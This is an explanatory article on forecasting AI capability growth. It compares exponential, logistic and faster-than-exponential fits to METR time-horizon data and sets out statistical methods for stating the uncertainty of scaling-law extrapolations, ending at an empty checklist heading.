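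*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kwa, West and colleagues also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR reports that an exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than either. It rejects the logistic, or S-shaped, curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data on such a curve can yield "wildly different asymptotes".

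### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that had each led the field, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

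They also proposed a reason for a slowdown, in a formula with two parts:

horizon = γ1·base·(1 + γ2·reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model. "Reasoning" is the ability developers add by training the model to work through a problem in writing, as OpenAI first did with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, weighted by γ1 and γ2 respectively. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this account, growth kept looking exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as the base models levelled off, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough follows.

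Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified case, in which the horizon is a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last midpoint. On METR's logarithmic axis, the product can only bend downwards, because each curve's relative growth rate falls from the start. The measured horizons bent upwards around 2024, when the doubling time became shorter. The two-part formula can reproduce that bend because reasoning enters late, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

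The table shows each curve's error on the 15 horizons. The unit is evidently squared minutes, since every horizon was a few hours or less.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

The last row shows that the errors in the table can't be used to rank the formulas. METR's exponential is the two-part exponential with γ2 = 0, so if both were fitted to the quantity in the table, the two-part formula's error could not be larger. It is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part formulas to successes and failures on individual tasks and METR's exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They fitted only the single S-curve to the quantity in the table.

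### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

Whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms determines which models the curve has to match most closely. Suppose a curve overestimates GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% and GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes by a factor of two. The GPT-5 error counts about 12 times as much as the GPT-4 error when errors are squared in minutes, but the GPT-4 error counts about 53 times as much when they are squared in logarithms.

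When a curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, large relative errors on the early models can therefore barely increase the total error. For example, an S-curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 3.4 hours, passing through o1's horizon of 40 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 23 seconds. That is a tenth of the measured value, but the error is only 3.6 minutes.

Squared error in the logarithm of the time horizon suits these data better than squared error in minutes. Least squares works best when the measurements are about equally uncertain. The uncertainty in a time horizon is often a factor of two in either direction, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 and an hour or more for GPT-5. Squared error in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. Someone who believes the trend changed recently has a reason to favour recent models, but could do so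 openly by leaving out the old ones.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, note that they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to, and write that the data alone cannot rule out either view. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

### The horizons that came afterwards

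Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling, but we can estimate it, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons for the models released on either side of the inflection date. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before it, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 110 minutes. If the curve passes through both points, its ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours. This fit typically misses by 5 minutes, which would move either limit by about 10 minutes.

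METR has since published these horizons, among others.

| Model | Date METR published it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 November 2026 | About a work week |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The last comes from Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer, so its horizon is not strictly comparable with the others.

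Two models had therefore passed the fitted S-curve's ceiling before Ge and colleagues published. A single estimate is too noisy to refute the curve, but for Opus 4.6 even the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, so the curve was wrong. A 40-hour work week is more than ten times the ceiling.

The two-part formula did not do much better. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, the exponential reaches about 7 hours by that date. The formula's reasoning part was then near its midpoint and its base part was mostly exhausted, so the total could only roughly double, to around 14 hours. No data could contradict the formula if its defenders count any continued growth as one of the new breakthroughs it allows.

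The exponential with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. Starting from Opus 4.5's result, it gives about 16 hours a year later, less than half of what METR found. Cotra (2026) describes a similar underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she considered this much too conservative.

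The horizon could still level off eventually. If it were following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, its doubling time at 40 hours would be only 11% longer than it was early on, for example 4 months instead of 3.6. Estimates of the doubling time are not precise enough to rule that out.

### Four trajectories through the same data

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a reanalysis that Jonas Moss published in February 2026. Moss used item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. He let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, one levels off, and the other two, a quadratic and a power law, grew faster than an exponential when fitted.

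All four shapes fitted the data almost equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four. Adding METR's older models reduced the difference in scores to about three points, although all of the smooth curves fitted the change of pace around 2024 poorly. The four forecasts diverge widely over the following years. The horizon almost never reaches one month under the levelling shape, but eventually does under each of the others.

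Moss's data included GPT-5.2, which was already above Ge and colleagues' ceiling. A curve that levels off could still fit these data with a higher ceiling. His scores come from predicting left-out results within the observed period, so they do not test the forecasts.

### Whether the measure bends the curve

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves METR's line up or down without changing its slope, but one that affects mainly the newest models can create or hide a bend.

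METR's note of March 2026 describes several errors that affect the newest models most. Because there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve for Opus 4.6, failures on very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect. The formula for the chance of success gives almost no chance of failure on such tasks, so a few failures lead to a small fitted β, which makes the curve shallower and moves the point where it crosses 50% to a longer task. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record.

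Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. METR also probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest estimates. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers the correction very uncertain. Most of these changes would flatten the recent end of the chart and weaken the evidence for acceleration. The early S-curve would still be too low, because even the lowest estimate in the note, which combines several of these changes, is 5 hours 9 minutes.

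The slope over the whole period is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias has not been tested: if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, which could change the slope.

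Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on the chart represent equal steps in difficulty. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans need with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and are the same height on the chart.

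A small improvement in ability can thus produce a large jump in the horizon. This effect mostly concerns models from around the time of GPT-4 and hardly changes the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted ability without converting it to human time, the points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length in the same way beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again there, the horizon could rise sharply with little change in the models, and if it rises more steeply, the horizon could level off while the models keep improving.

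### Faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

Other measures also suggest acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a November 2026 METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index combining many benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Such help could shorten doubling times, since better models would speed up the work on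 their successors.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a forecast that proved much too low. The forecast was for a different horizon, which covers problems that a model solves without writing out its reasoning. Forecasters with data up to April 2026 expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model solved so much of the test.

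A single change of pace around 2024, from a doubling time of seven months to one of about four, would explain most of the shortening without continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could reflect one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, so outsiders cannot check much of that evidence. Lee had warned in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact.

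The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, supported that warning for a while. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. A faster-than-exponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, according to a reply to tdo. This was about nine times too high. By Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon had reached about 70 minutes, partly because METR had corrected a mistake that made these estimates too low.

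These curves also have an asymptote, but it is a date rather than a ceiling, and the data fix it just as poorly. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, or after 72 months if each takes 5% less. The first three doublings take 9.8 months at 10% and 10.3 months at 5%, so a forecaster would have to detect a difference of about two weeks to tell which date to expect.

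Another criticism is that METR can check the answers to most of its tasks automatically, which also makes those tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. The November update added work that requires judgment, and the models did worse than people on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

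*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are much shorter than METR's and have grown more slowly than forecasts based on METR's results. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support the first claim. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at a few hours instead of a week. But they also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that month, whereas in March they completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the horizon on this work more than doubled in seven months, with no sign of a plateau.

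### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

Unlike the time horizon, ARC-AGI-3 has a maximum score. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

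The March scores were too low to determine the ceiling, and any limit of those models stopped mattering once the companies replaced them. The human results were better evidence of the ceiling because they showed that scores near 100% were possible.

Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard one.

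## How to state the uncertainty of an extrapolation

Readers can use an interval only if they know which errors it covers. For example, Khatri and colleagues give their ceilings a margin of 0.02, which covers differences between training runs but not the choice of formula. Changing the formula moved the ceiling by much more than that. A forecast from a scaling curve has five main sources of error.

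| Source of error | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test noise | Number of questions | More questions |
| Variation between runs | Repeat the training | More runs per scale |
| Constants within a formula | Profile likelihood, bootstrap | A wider range of scales, more precise scores |
| Choice of formula | Several formulas, high-end hold-outs | Runs at larger scales |
| Change of method | Past changes of method | Keep the method fixed |

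### Noise in the test and between runs

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If retraining the same model typically changes its true score by 2 points, the total error is about 2.5 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to about 2.1 points, because more questions don't reduce the variation between runs.

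Few published data sets contain enough repeat runs to measure that variation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted formulas to a public collection of language-model runs covering 232 combinations of model size, amount of data and length of training. The collection has only one run for 214 of these combinations. For the other 18, the losses from repeated runs usually agreed to within about 0.03, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36, which is about as large as the formulas' forecast errors.

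A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the variation. With three runs and normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the observed value. Pooling the repeats from several scales therefore makes sense if the variation seems similar at each.

Uncertainty estimated from repeated runs does not account for a change of method, however many runs there are. Bryant and Liu stress that a fit applies only to one type of model, one source of data and one training procedure. Zhao and Ren's forecast band for a loss curve also assumes that the power law is right and its floor is known. The band widens with distance from the observed runs, and estimating the floor would widen it further.

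*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) describes its intervals well. The researchers fitted their formulas to runs with smaller training budgets and measured the forecast errors on runs with larger ones. To get intervals for the average error, they resampled the held-out results 10,000 times without refitting the formulas. They explain that the intervals show how much the average depends on which results were held out, but don't include variation between training runs or errors in the fitted constants.

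### Why symmetric intervals mislead

Most fitting software reports a standard error for each constant, and readers take about two standard errors either side of the estimate as a 95% interval. This assumes that the fitting error rises like a parabola on both sides of the best fit. For a ceiling, the error often rises steeply below the best fit and hardly at all above it.

In the example with scores of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, the power law gives an estimated ceiling of 0.66, with a standard error of 0.24 if each test has 1,000 questions. The symmetric interval is 0.19 to 1.13. The lower end is too low because the model has already scored 0.50, and the upper end wrongly implies that the data rule out a curve with no ceiling.

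*On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) compares symmetric intervals of this kind with profile-likelihood intervals for models used in biology. The symmetric intervals were sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow. In one case, the symmetric interval was finite even though the data did not limit the constant on both sides, which a researcher relying on that interval would have missed.

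### Profile likelihood step by step

A profile likelihood avoids the parabola, because it refits the other constants for each possible ceiling. To turn the profile into an interval, the laboratory takes these steps:

1. Fix A at some value, such as 0.80, and refit D and B.
2. Divide each residual by the standard error of its score, square the results, add them up and halve the sum.
3. Subtract the same quantity for the best fit overall. The difference is the fall in log-likelihood.
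4. Repeat for other values of A and plot the fall against A.
5. Keep every A for which the fall is below 1.92.

The kept values form an approximate 95% interval. The threshold is 1.92, half of the 3.84 cutoff in the likelihood-ratio test. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025) uses the same threshold. The profile for the three scores is as follows.

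| Ceiling A | Fall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 |
| None (log-linear) | 0.56 |

The log-likelihood falls 1.92 below its best-fit value at a ceiling of about 0.49. It never falls that far for ceilings above the best estimate, because even the straight line, the limit of an infinitely high ceiling, is only 0.56 below the best fit. The interval therefore starts at about 0.49 and has no upper end. *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) notes that an infinite interval like this can occur even when there is a single best estimate. In *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012), a profile that levels off on one side, as this one does, gives only a lower bound.

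A laboratory should report this result as a lower limit of 0.49 and state that the data do not establish an upper limit. By definition, the score cannot exceed 1.00, so writing "0.49 to 1.00" without explanation would make the 1.00 look like a finding. The lower limit is not very informative either, since it is roughly the score the model has already reached. If the scores stayed the same, the laboratory would need about 3,400 questions per test to rule out the straight line and about 10,000 to rule out a ceiling of 100%.

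An interval can also appear to have an upper end when the data do not set one. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) estimated the size at which cells begin to die inside a growing ball of tumour cells. The upper end of the interval coincided with the largest ball observed, so the researchers concluded that the data probably set only a lower limit on this size. Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings of exactly 100% call for the same caution, because 100% was the highest value the search allowed.

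The same steps work for a forecast. Instead of fixing A, the laboratory fixes the predicted score at 1,000 units, refits the constants and records the fall. With the power law, the 95% interval for the model's true score at that scale is 0.48 to 0.65. The three scores therefore bound the forecast above and below, although they set no upper limit on the ceiling.

*Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* uses an alternative that needs no refitting. The researchers drew many random sets of constants, kept those whose log-likelihood was within a threshold of the best, and took the range of their predictions. With three constants, the threshold is about 3.9 instead of 1.92 because it accounts for all three at once, which makes the interval wider.

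### How the bootstrap works and fails

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the formula to many altered versions of the data. The simplest form creates each version by randomly drawing as many runs as the data set contains, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. After a few thousand refits, the middle 95% of the fitted ceilings is the interval.

Bootstrapping by resampling runs with replacement fails when there are few scales. With three runs, only two in nine resamples include all three, and the others cannot determine three constants. Measurements from one long training run are not independent, so resampling them individually makes the interval too narrow. Resampling blocks of consecutive measurements, or whole runs if there are several, reduces this problem.

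Barkeshli and colleagues kept every scale and altered the losses instead. They fitted a power law with a floor, flipped the sign of each residual with probability one half, added the residuals back to the fitted curve and refitted the power law. They did this 4,000 times per curve and corrected the resulting interval for bias and skew. This method also fails in the three-score example. The power law passes exactly through all three scores, so the residuals are zero, every refit gives a ceiling of 0.66, and the interval has no width.

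A laboratory that knows the size of its measurement errors can simulate them by repeatedly adding random errors to the fitted scores and refitting the curve. In the three-score example, about 15% of the simulated data sets show no slowdown and so have no ceiling, and roughly another 13% give a ceiling above 100%. The laboratory should count a missing ceiling as infinitely high, because discarding those cases as failed fits would give the interval an upper end that the data do not support. Barkeshli and colleagues discarded failed refits. This is harmless if the optimizer fails only rarely and by accident, but a report should give the number and cause of the failures.

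*Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals can also miss the true value too often in large samples, but it computed each interval from only ten refits, which is very few for estimating the endpoints. The intervals are also too narrow when the optimizer stops early, as Besiroglu and colleagues found for the Chinchilla fit.

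Running more bootstrap refits cannot correct a wrong formula. Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to small networks that recognise handwritten digits and used it to forecast the loss of the runs with the most compute. The typical error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, or a factor of about 1.4. This error stayed between 0.328 and 0.334 over 200 bootstrap refits, so the refits were consistent but all wrong. The formula was unsuitable because it has no term for overfitting, and these networks saw the same examples many times.

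### Showing every plausible formula

The simplest way to show uncertainty about the formula is to plot the forecasts of every formula that fits acceptably. In the three-score example, at least three formulas do.

| Compute | Log-sigmoid | Power law with a ceiling | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
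| Ceiling | 0.57 | 0.66 | None |

For each formula, a forecaster can draw a band showing the range of forecasts from fits that are nearly as good as the best one. The certified envelopes in *Ambiguous Fits* are an example. The result still depends on which formulas the forecaster includes. Formulas that all flatten may agree closely and still be wrong, so the set should include at least one that keeps rising, if the data allow it.

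### Why averaging by fit cannot settle the dispute

Bayesian model averaging combines the formulas' forecasts into one, weighting each formula by its probability given the data. To find the weights, the forecaster multiplies each formula's prior probability by the probability the formula gives the data, then rescales the products to add up to 1. A common shortcut makes each weight proportional to e^(−AIC/2), or uses BIC in place of AIC. When the measurement errors are known, AIC is the sum of the squared residuals, with each residual divided by its standard error before squaring, plus 2 for each fitted constant.

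In the three-score example, the power law and the log-sigmoid each have three constants and fit the scores exactly, so each has an AIC of 6. The straight line has an AIC of about 5.1. The resulting weights are 28% for the power law, 28% for the log-sigmoid and 44% for the straight line, and the weighted average forecast at 1,000 units is 0.57. There is no average ceiling, because the straight line, which has the largest weight, has no ceiling.

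If the laboratory used 10,000 questions and got the same scores, the weight of the straight line would fall to about half a percent, but the other two formulas would keep equal weights, even though their ceilings differ by nine points. A million questions would not separate them either, because both pass exactly through the scores. Unless the observed points distinguish the formulas, their weights depend only on the prior and on the penalty for extra constants.

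*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which even perfect data would not help determine the ceiling. In one, growth is exactly exponential until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so curves with different ceilings are identical before they slow down.

The other example is a simulated epidemic in a population split into two groups, with 10% of the people in one and 90% in the other. In the first version, most of the larger group is immune. In the second, nobody in the larger group is immune, but infected people take ten days to become infectious. The two versions' case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge sharply.

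Sandberg and colleagues also quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth formulas and found that measures of fit were a poor guide to which formula had produced the data.

A forecaster can use fit-based weights to rule out formulas that clearly miss the observed points, but the weights cannot measure how probable each continuation of the curve is. A forecaster who reports a 44% chance of no ceiling should explain that this figure assumes equal prior probabilities for three chosen formulas.

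### Stacking on larger scales

In stacking, the researcher instead chooses the weights that make the formulas' combined prediction most accurate on a high-end hold-out. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a power law predicts 58% for a held-out run, a straight line predicts 64%, and the run scores 60%. A weight of two thirds on the power law and one third on the line gives 60%. If the two formulas, refitted to all the runs, predict 61% and 70% for the next scale, the same weights give a stacked forecast of 64%.

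Stacking does not assume that any of the formulas is true, and it can cancel errors in opposite directions. But one held-out run is too little evidence to set a weight, so the researcher should use several cut-offs and preferably several curves. The weights also apply only to forecasts over similar distances. If the real curve is flattening, the straight line's error grows with distance, so a weight that suits a twofold extrapolation will be too large for a hundredfold one.

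### A stated prior on the ceiling

When the data do not determine the ceiling, a forecaster can supply outside knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the plausible ceilings. The prior might be based on the scores of human experts, errors in the answer key, or similar methods whose curves have already levelled off. A fitting procedure that searches for the ceiling A only between two limits also uses a prior, though an implicit one.

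Suppose the laboratory considers all ceilings between 0.50 and 1.00 equally likely before it sees the three scores. The middle of this prior is 0.75. Multiplying the prior by the profile likelihood, a rough substitute for the full Bayesian calculation, moves the middle to about 0.76. A colleague whose prior covers only 0.50 to 0.70 would get about 0.62 from the same scores. Plotting the prior and the result together shows that the data contributed almost nothing.

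A simulation by Sandberg and colleagues shows how a prior can make an estimate look better than it is. They took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and repeated the estimate 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they also supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to the true ceiling, but the prior already had a mean of 1. A fairer test would repeat the simulation with true ceilings of 0.5 and 1.5.

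They also warn that ceilings estimated before the curve's midpoint tend to be near twice the current value, and suggest treating such estimates as lower bounds. But if the slowdown probably sets in strongly as soon as the curve starts to rise, they advise treating the estimate as an upper bound. The forecaster needs to know something about the cause of the slowdown to choose between the two.

Some limits can be calculated instead of estimated from the data. The worst loss in Bryant and Liu's formula is that of a model that has learned nothing and gives all K possible answers the same probability. This loss is ln K, or about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Fixing it at that value leaves one fewer constant to estimate.

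### A network trained on artificial curves

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves, which serve as its prior. They generated the curves from several formulas with random constants, added noise, and gave some of them bends. Given the first part of a new curve, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 narrow ranges of possible values at a larger scale. Training took less than three hours on one graphics processor, and each forecast takes a single pass through the network.

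The table compares the typical forecast error, in logarithmic units, with that of the best of five ordinary formulas that Lee and colleagues fitted.

| Data | Network | Best ordinary formula |
|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 44 language curves | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 192 large-language-model curves | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.034 | 0.047 |

The network was less accurate than the best formula on some simple curves, such as those for translation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the complicated shapes in its training data caused this. They had adjusted the artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones from various fields, so the test was not completely independent. They also removed two curves from the large-language-model collection, one of them because its loss had levelled off, so these results are weak evidence about plateaus.

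Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Lee and colleagues report it only indirectly, as the average squared difference between the stated and actual frequencies, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. The network had a lower error than the other Bayesian methods on three of the four groups of data, but one of the ordinary formulas did better on the image curves, with an error of 0.04.

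The typical difference, found by taking square roots, is between 23 and 34 percentage points. Some of this difference may be unavoidable if Lee and colleagues calculated it separately for each curve, because the later points of a curve often all lie above the forecast or all below it. Even so, the figures do not justify trusting the network's 90% intervals to contain the truth 90% of the time. The intervals also do not account for the possibility that an improving curve bends again.

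### Forecasting a score at a named scale

A forecast for a specific amount of compute is safer than an estimate of the ceiling. In the example, the three formulas' forecasts at 1,000 units differ by seven points, but two of the formulas have ceilings of 0.57 and 0.66, and the third has no ceiling. A laboratory can also check the forecast by training one more model, but it can't check a ceiling that way.

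Naming a scale for the forecast helps less the further that scale is from the data, and it helps only where the formulas give similar forecasts. At a million units, the forecasts range from 0.57 to 0.91, which is too wide a range for naming that scale to help. The scale should also matter for a decision, such as the size of the next run the laboratory can afford.

The 95% interval at 1,000 units is 0.48 to 0.65 for the power law. The log-sigmoid gives almost the same interval if its ceiling cannot exceed 100%, and the straight line gives 0.56 to 0.65. A report could therefore read:

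> After 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, the model scored 30%, 42% and 50% on tests of 1,000 questions. With the same method, data and test, its true score at 1,000 units will probably be between 48% and 65%. The log-sigmoid predicts 54%, the power law with a ceiling 55%, and the log-linear form 61%. The 48% to 65% range covers test noise and uncertainty in the constants of these three formulas. It does not cover other formulas or variation between training runs, which the laboratory has not measured. The scores do not determine a ceiling and are compatible with a curve that has not begun to flatten.

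The range is for the model's true score. A score measured on another 1,000 questions would have its own sampling error, so its range would be about a point wider at each end. If retraining typically changed the true scores by 2 points, the range would have to be considerably wider.

In their fit to particle-collision data, Uslu and colleagues report the usual power-law constants and also the height of each term at a typical scale, 6.6 million parameters and 60 million training examples, where the data determine it well. This is useful because the usual constants give the curve's height at one parameter or one training example, far outside the data, where the estimate is uncertain and closely tied to the exponent.

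### Checking past forecasts

Forecasters can test their intervals by saving each one before the result is known and counting how many contain the outcome. Of 20 independent 90% intervals, about 18 should contain it. A count of 16 or fewer is weak evidence of a problem, because sound intervals would produce it about 13% of the time. A count of 14 or fewer is strong evidence, since it would occur only about 1% of the time if the intervals were sound.

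Researchers can get more cases for a coverage check by holding out the high end of old curves and forecasting it, provided they use exactly the procedure planned for the real forecast. Ten curves with two forecasts each are better evidence than one curve with twenty, and it helps to count the successes separately for each extrapolation distance. Coverage can't be checked for ceilings, except in simulations.

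A forecaster can also use past errors to set the width of new intervals, which is called conformal prediction. With 19 past errors sorted by size, the forecaster takes the 18th smallest, then adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones, the interval contains the result at least 90% of the time, even if the formula is wrong. This condition fails if the new forecast extrapolates further than the old ones or if the method has changed.

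Bryant and Liu propose conformal intervals because even a good formula sometimes fails. Their formula gave the most accurate typical forecast in all but 2 of 18 tests with more compute or data.

### Choosing the next run

If the formulas still disagree too much for a decision, the next experiment should be the one that reduces the disagreement most for its cost. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automate this choice for one formula at a time:

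1. Fit the formula to the existing runs from many starting points, and keep the different sets of constants that fit well.
2. For each possible new run, calculate how much its result would probably reduce the uncertainty of the forecast at the target scale. This includes the uncertainty around each fit and the disagreement between fits.
3. Divide the expected reduction by the cost of the run raised to the power 0.4.
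4. Carry out the run with the highest score, refit and repeat.

With the power 0.4, a run that costs ten times as much must have an expected reduction about 2.5 times as large. Li and colleagues tested the method on 65 scaling formulas in eight kinds of task by revealing the results of existing runs one at a time. The table gives the average R² for the held-out target runs, with values below −1 counted as −1. The chosen and random runs used 10% of the total cost in six tasks and 50% in the other two.

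| Runs used in the fit | Average R² at the target |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the method | 0.79 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 |
| Cheapest half | 0.32 |
| Most expensive half | 0.61 |
| All | 0.71 |

The chosen runs did better than the complete set because the formulas were not exactly right. When many of the runs use little compute, the fitted curve can match the small scales well but miss the target. Li and colleagues also fitted one formula from 2,048 starting points to the 12% of their runs that used the least compute. The constants that gave small errors on those runs often gave large errors at the target.

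The results varied between tasks, and the average R² was only 0.22 for choosing a learning rate and batch size. The method also looks only one run ahead, and Li and colleagues warn that it may fail if performance changes abruptly at a scale that neither the small runs nor the formula reveals.

Forecasters can apply the same idea to different formulas by treating each one as another plausible fit. In the three-score example, a run at 0.1 units would distinguish the log-sigmoid from the power law better than the more obvious next run at 1,000 units. At 1,000 units the two formulas differ by only about one point, which a test of 1,000 questions cannot detect. At 0.1 units they differ by more than five points, about five standard errors, and the run takes a ten-thousandth as much compute.

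The small run is worth doing, but it mainly tests the early part of the curve. If the score is 0.18, the power law is wrong at small scales, but it may still describe the approach to the ceiling. The result changes the forecast for large scales only if the forecaster believes one formula covers the whole range. The run at 1,000 units takes more compute but relies less on this assumption, and it can distinguish both curves from the straight line.

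*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* instead saves compute by training models of many sizes for a short time, predicting how low each one's loss will fall, and continuing only with the most promising. This produced accurate scaling laws with up to 98.7% less compute than training every model fully. The method searches for the lowest losses within a chosen range of compute, so it is less suited to deciding between formulas that agree in that range but differ beyond it.

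### A reporting checklist

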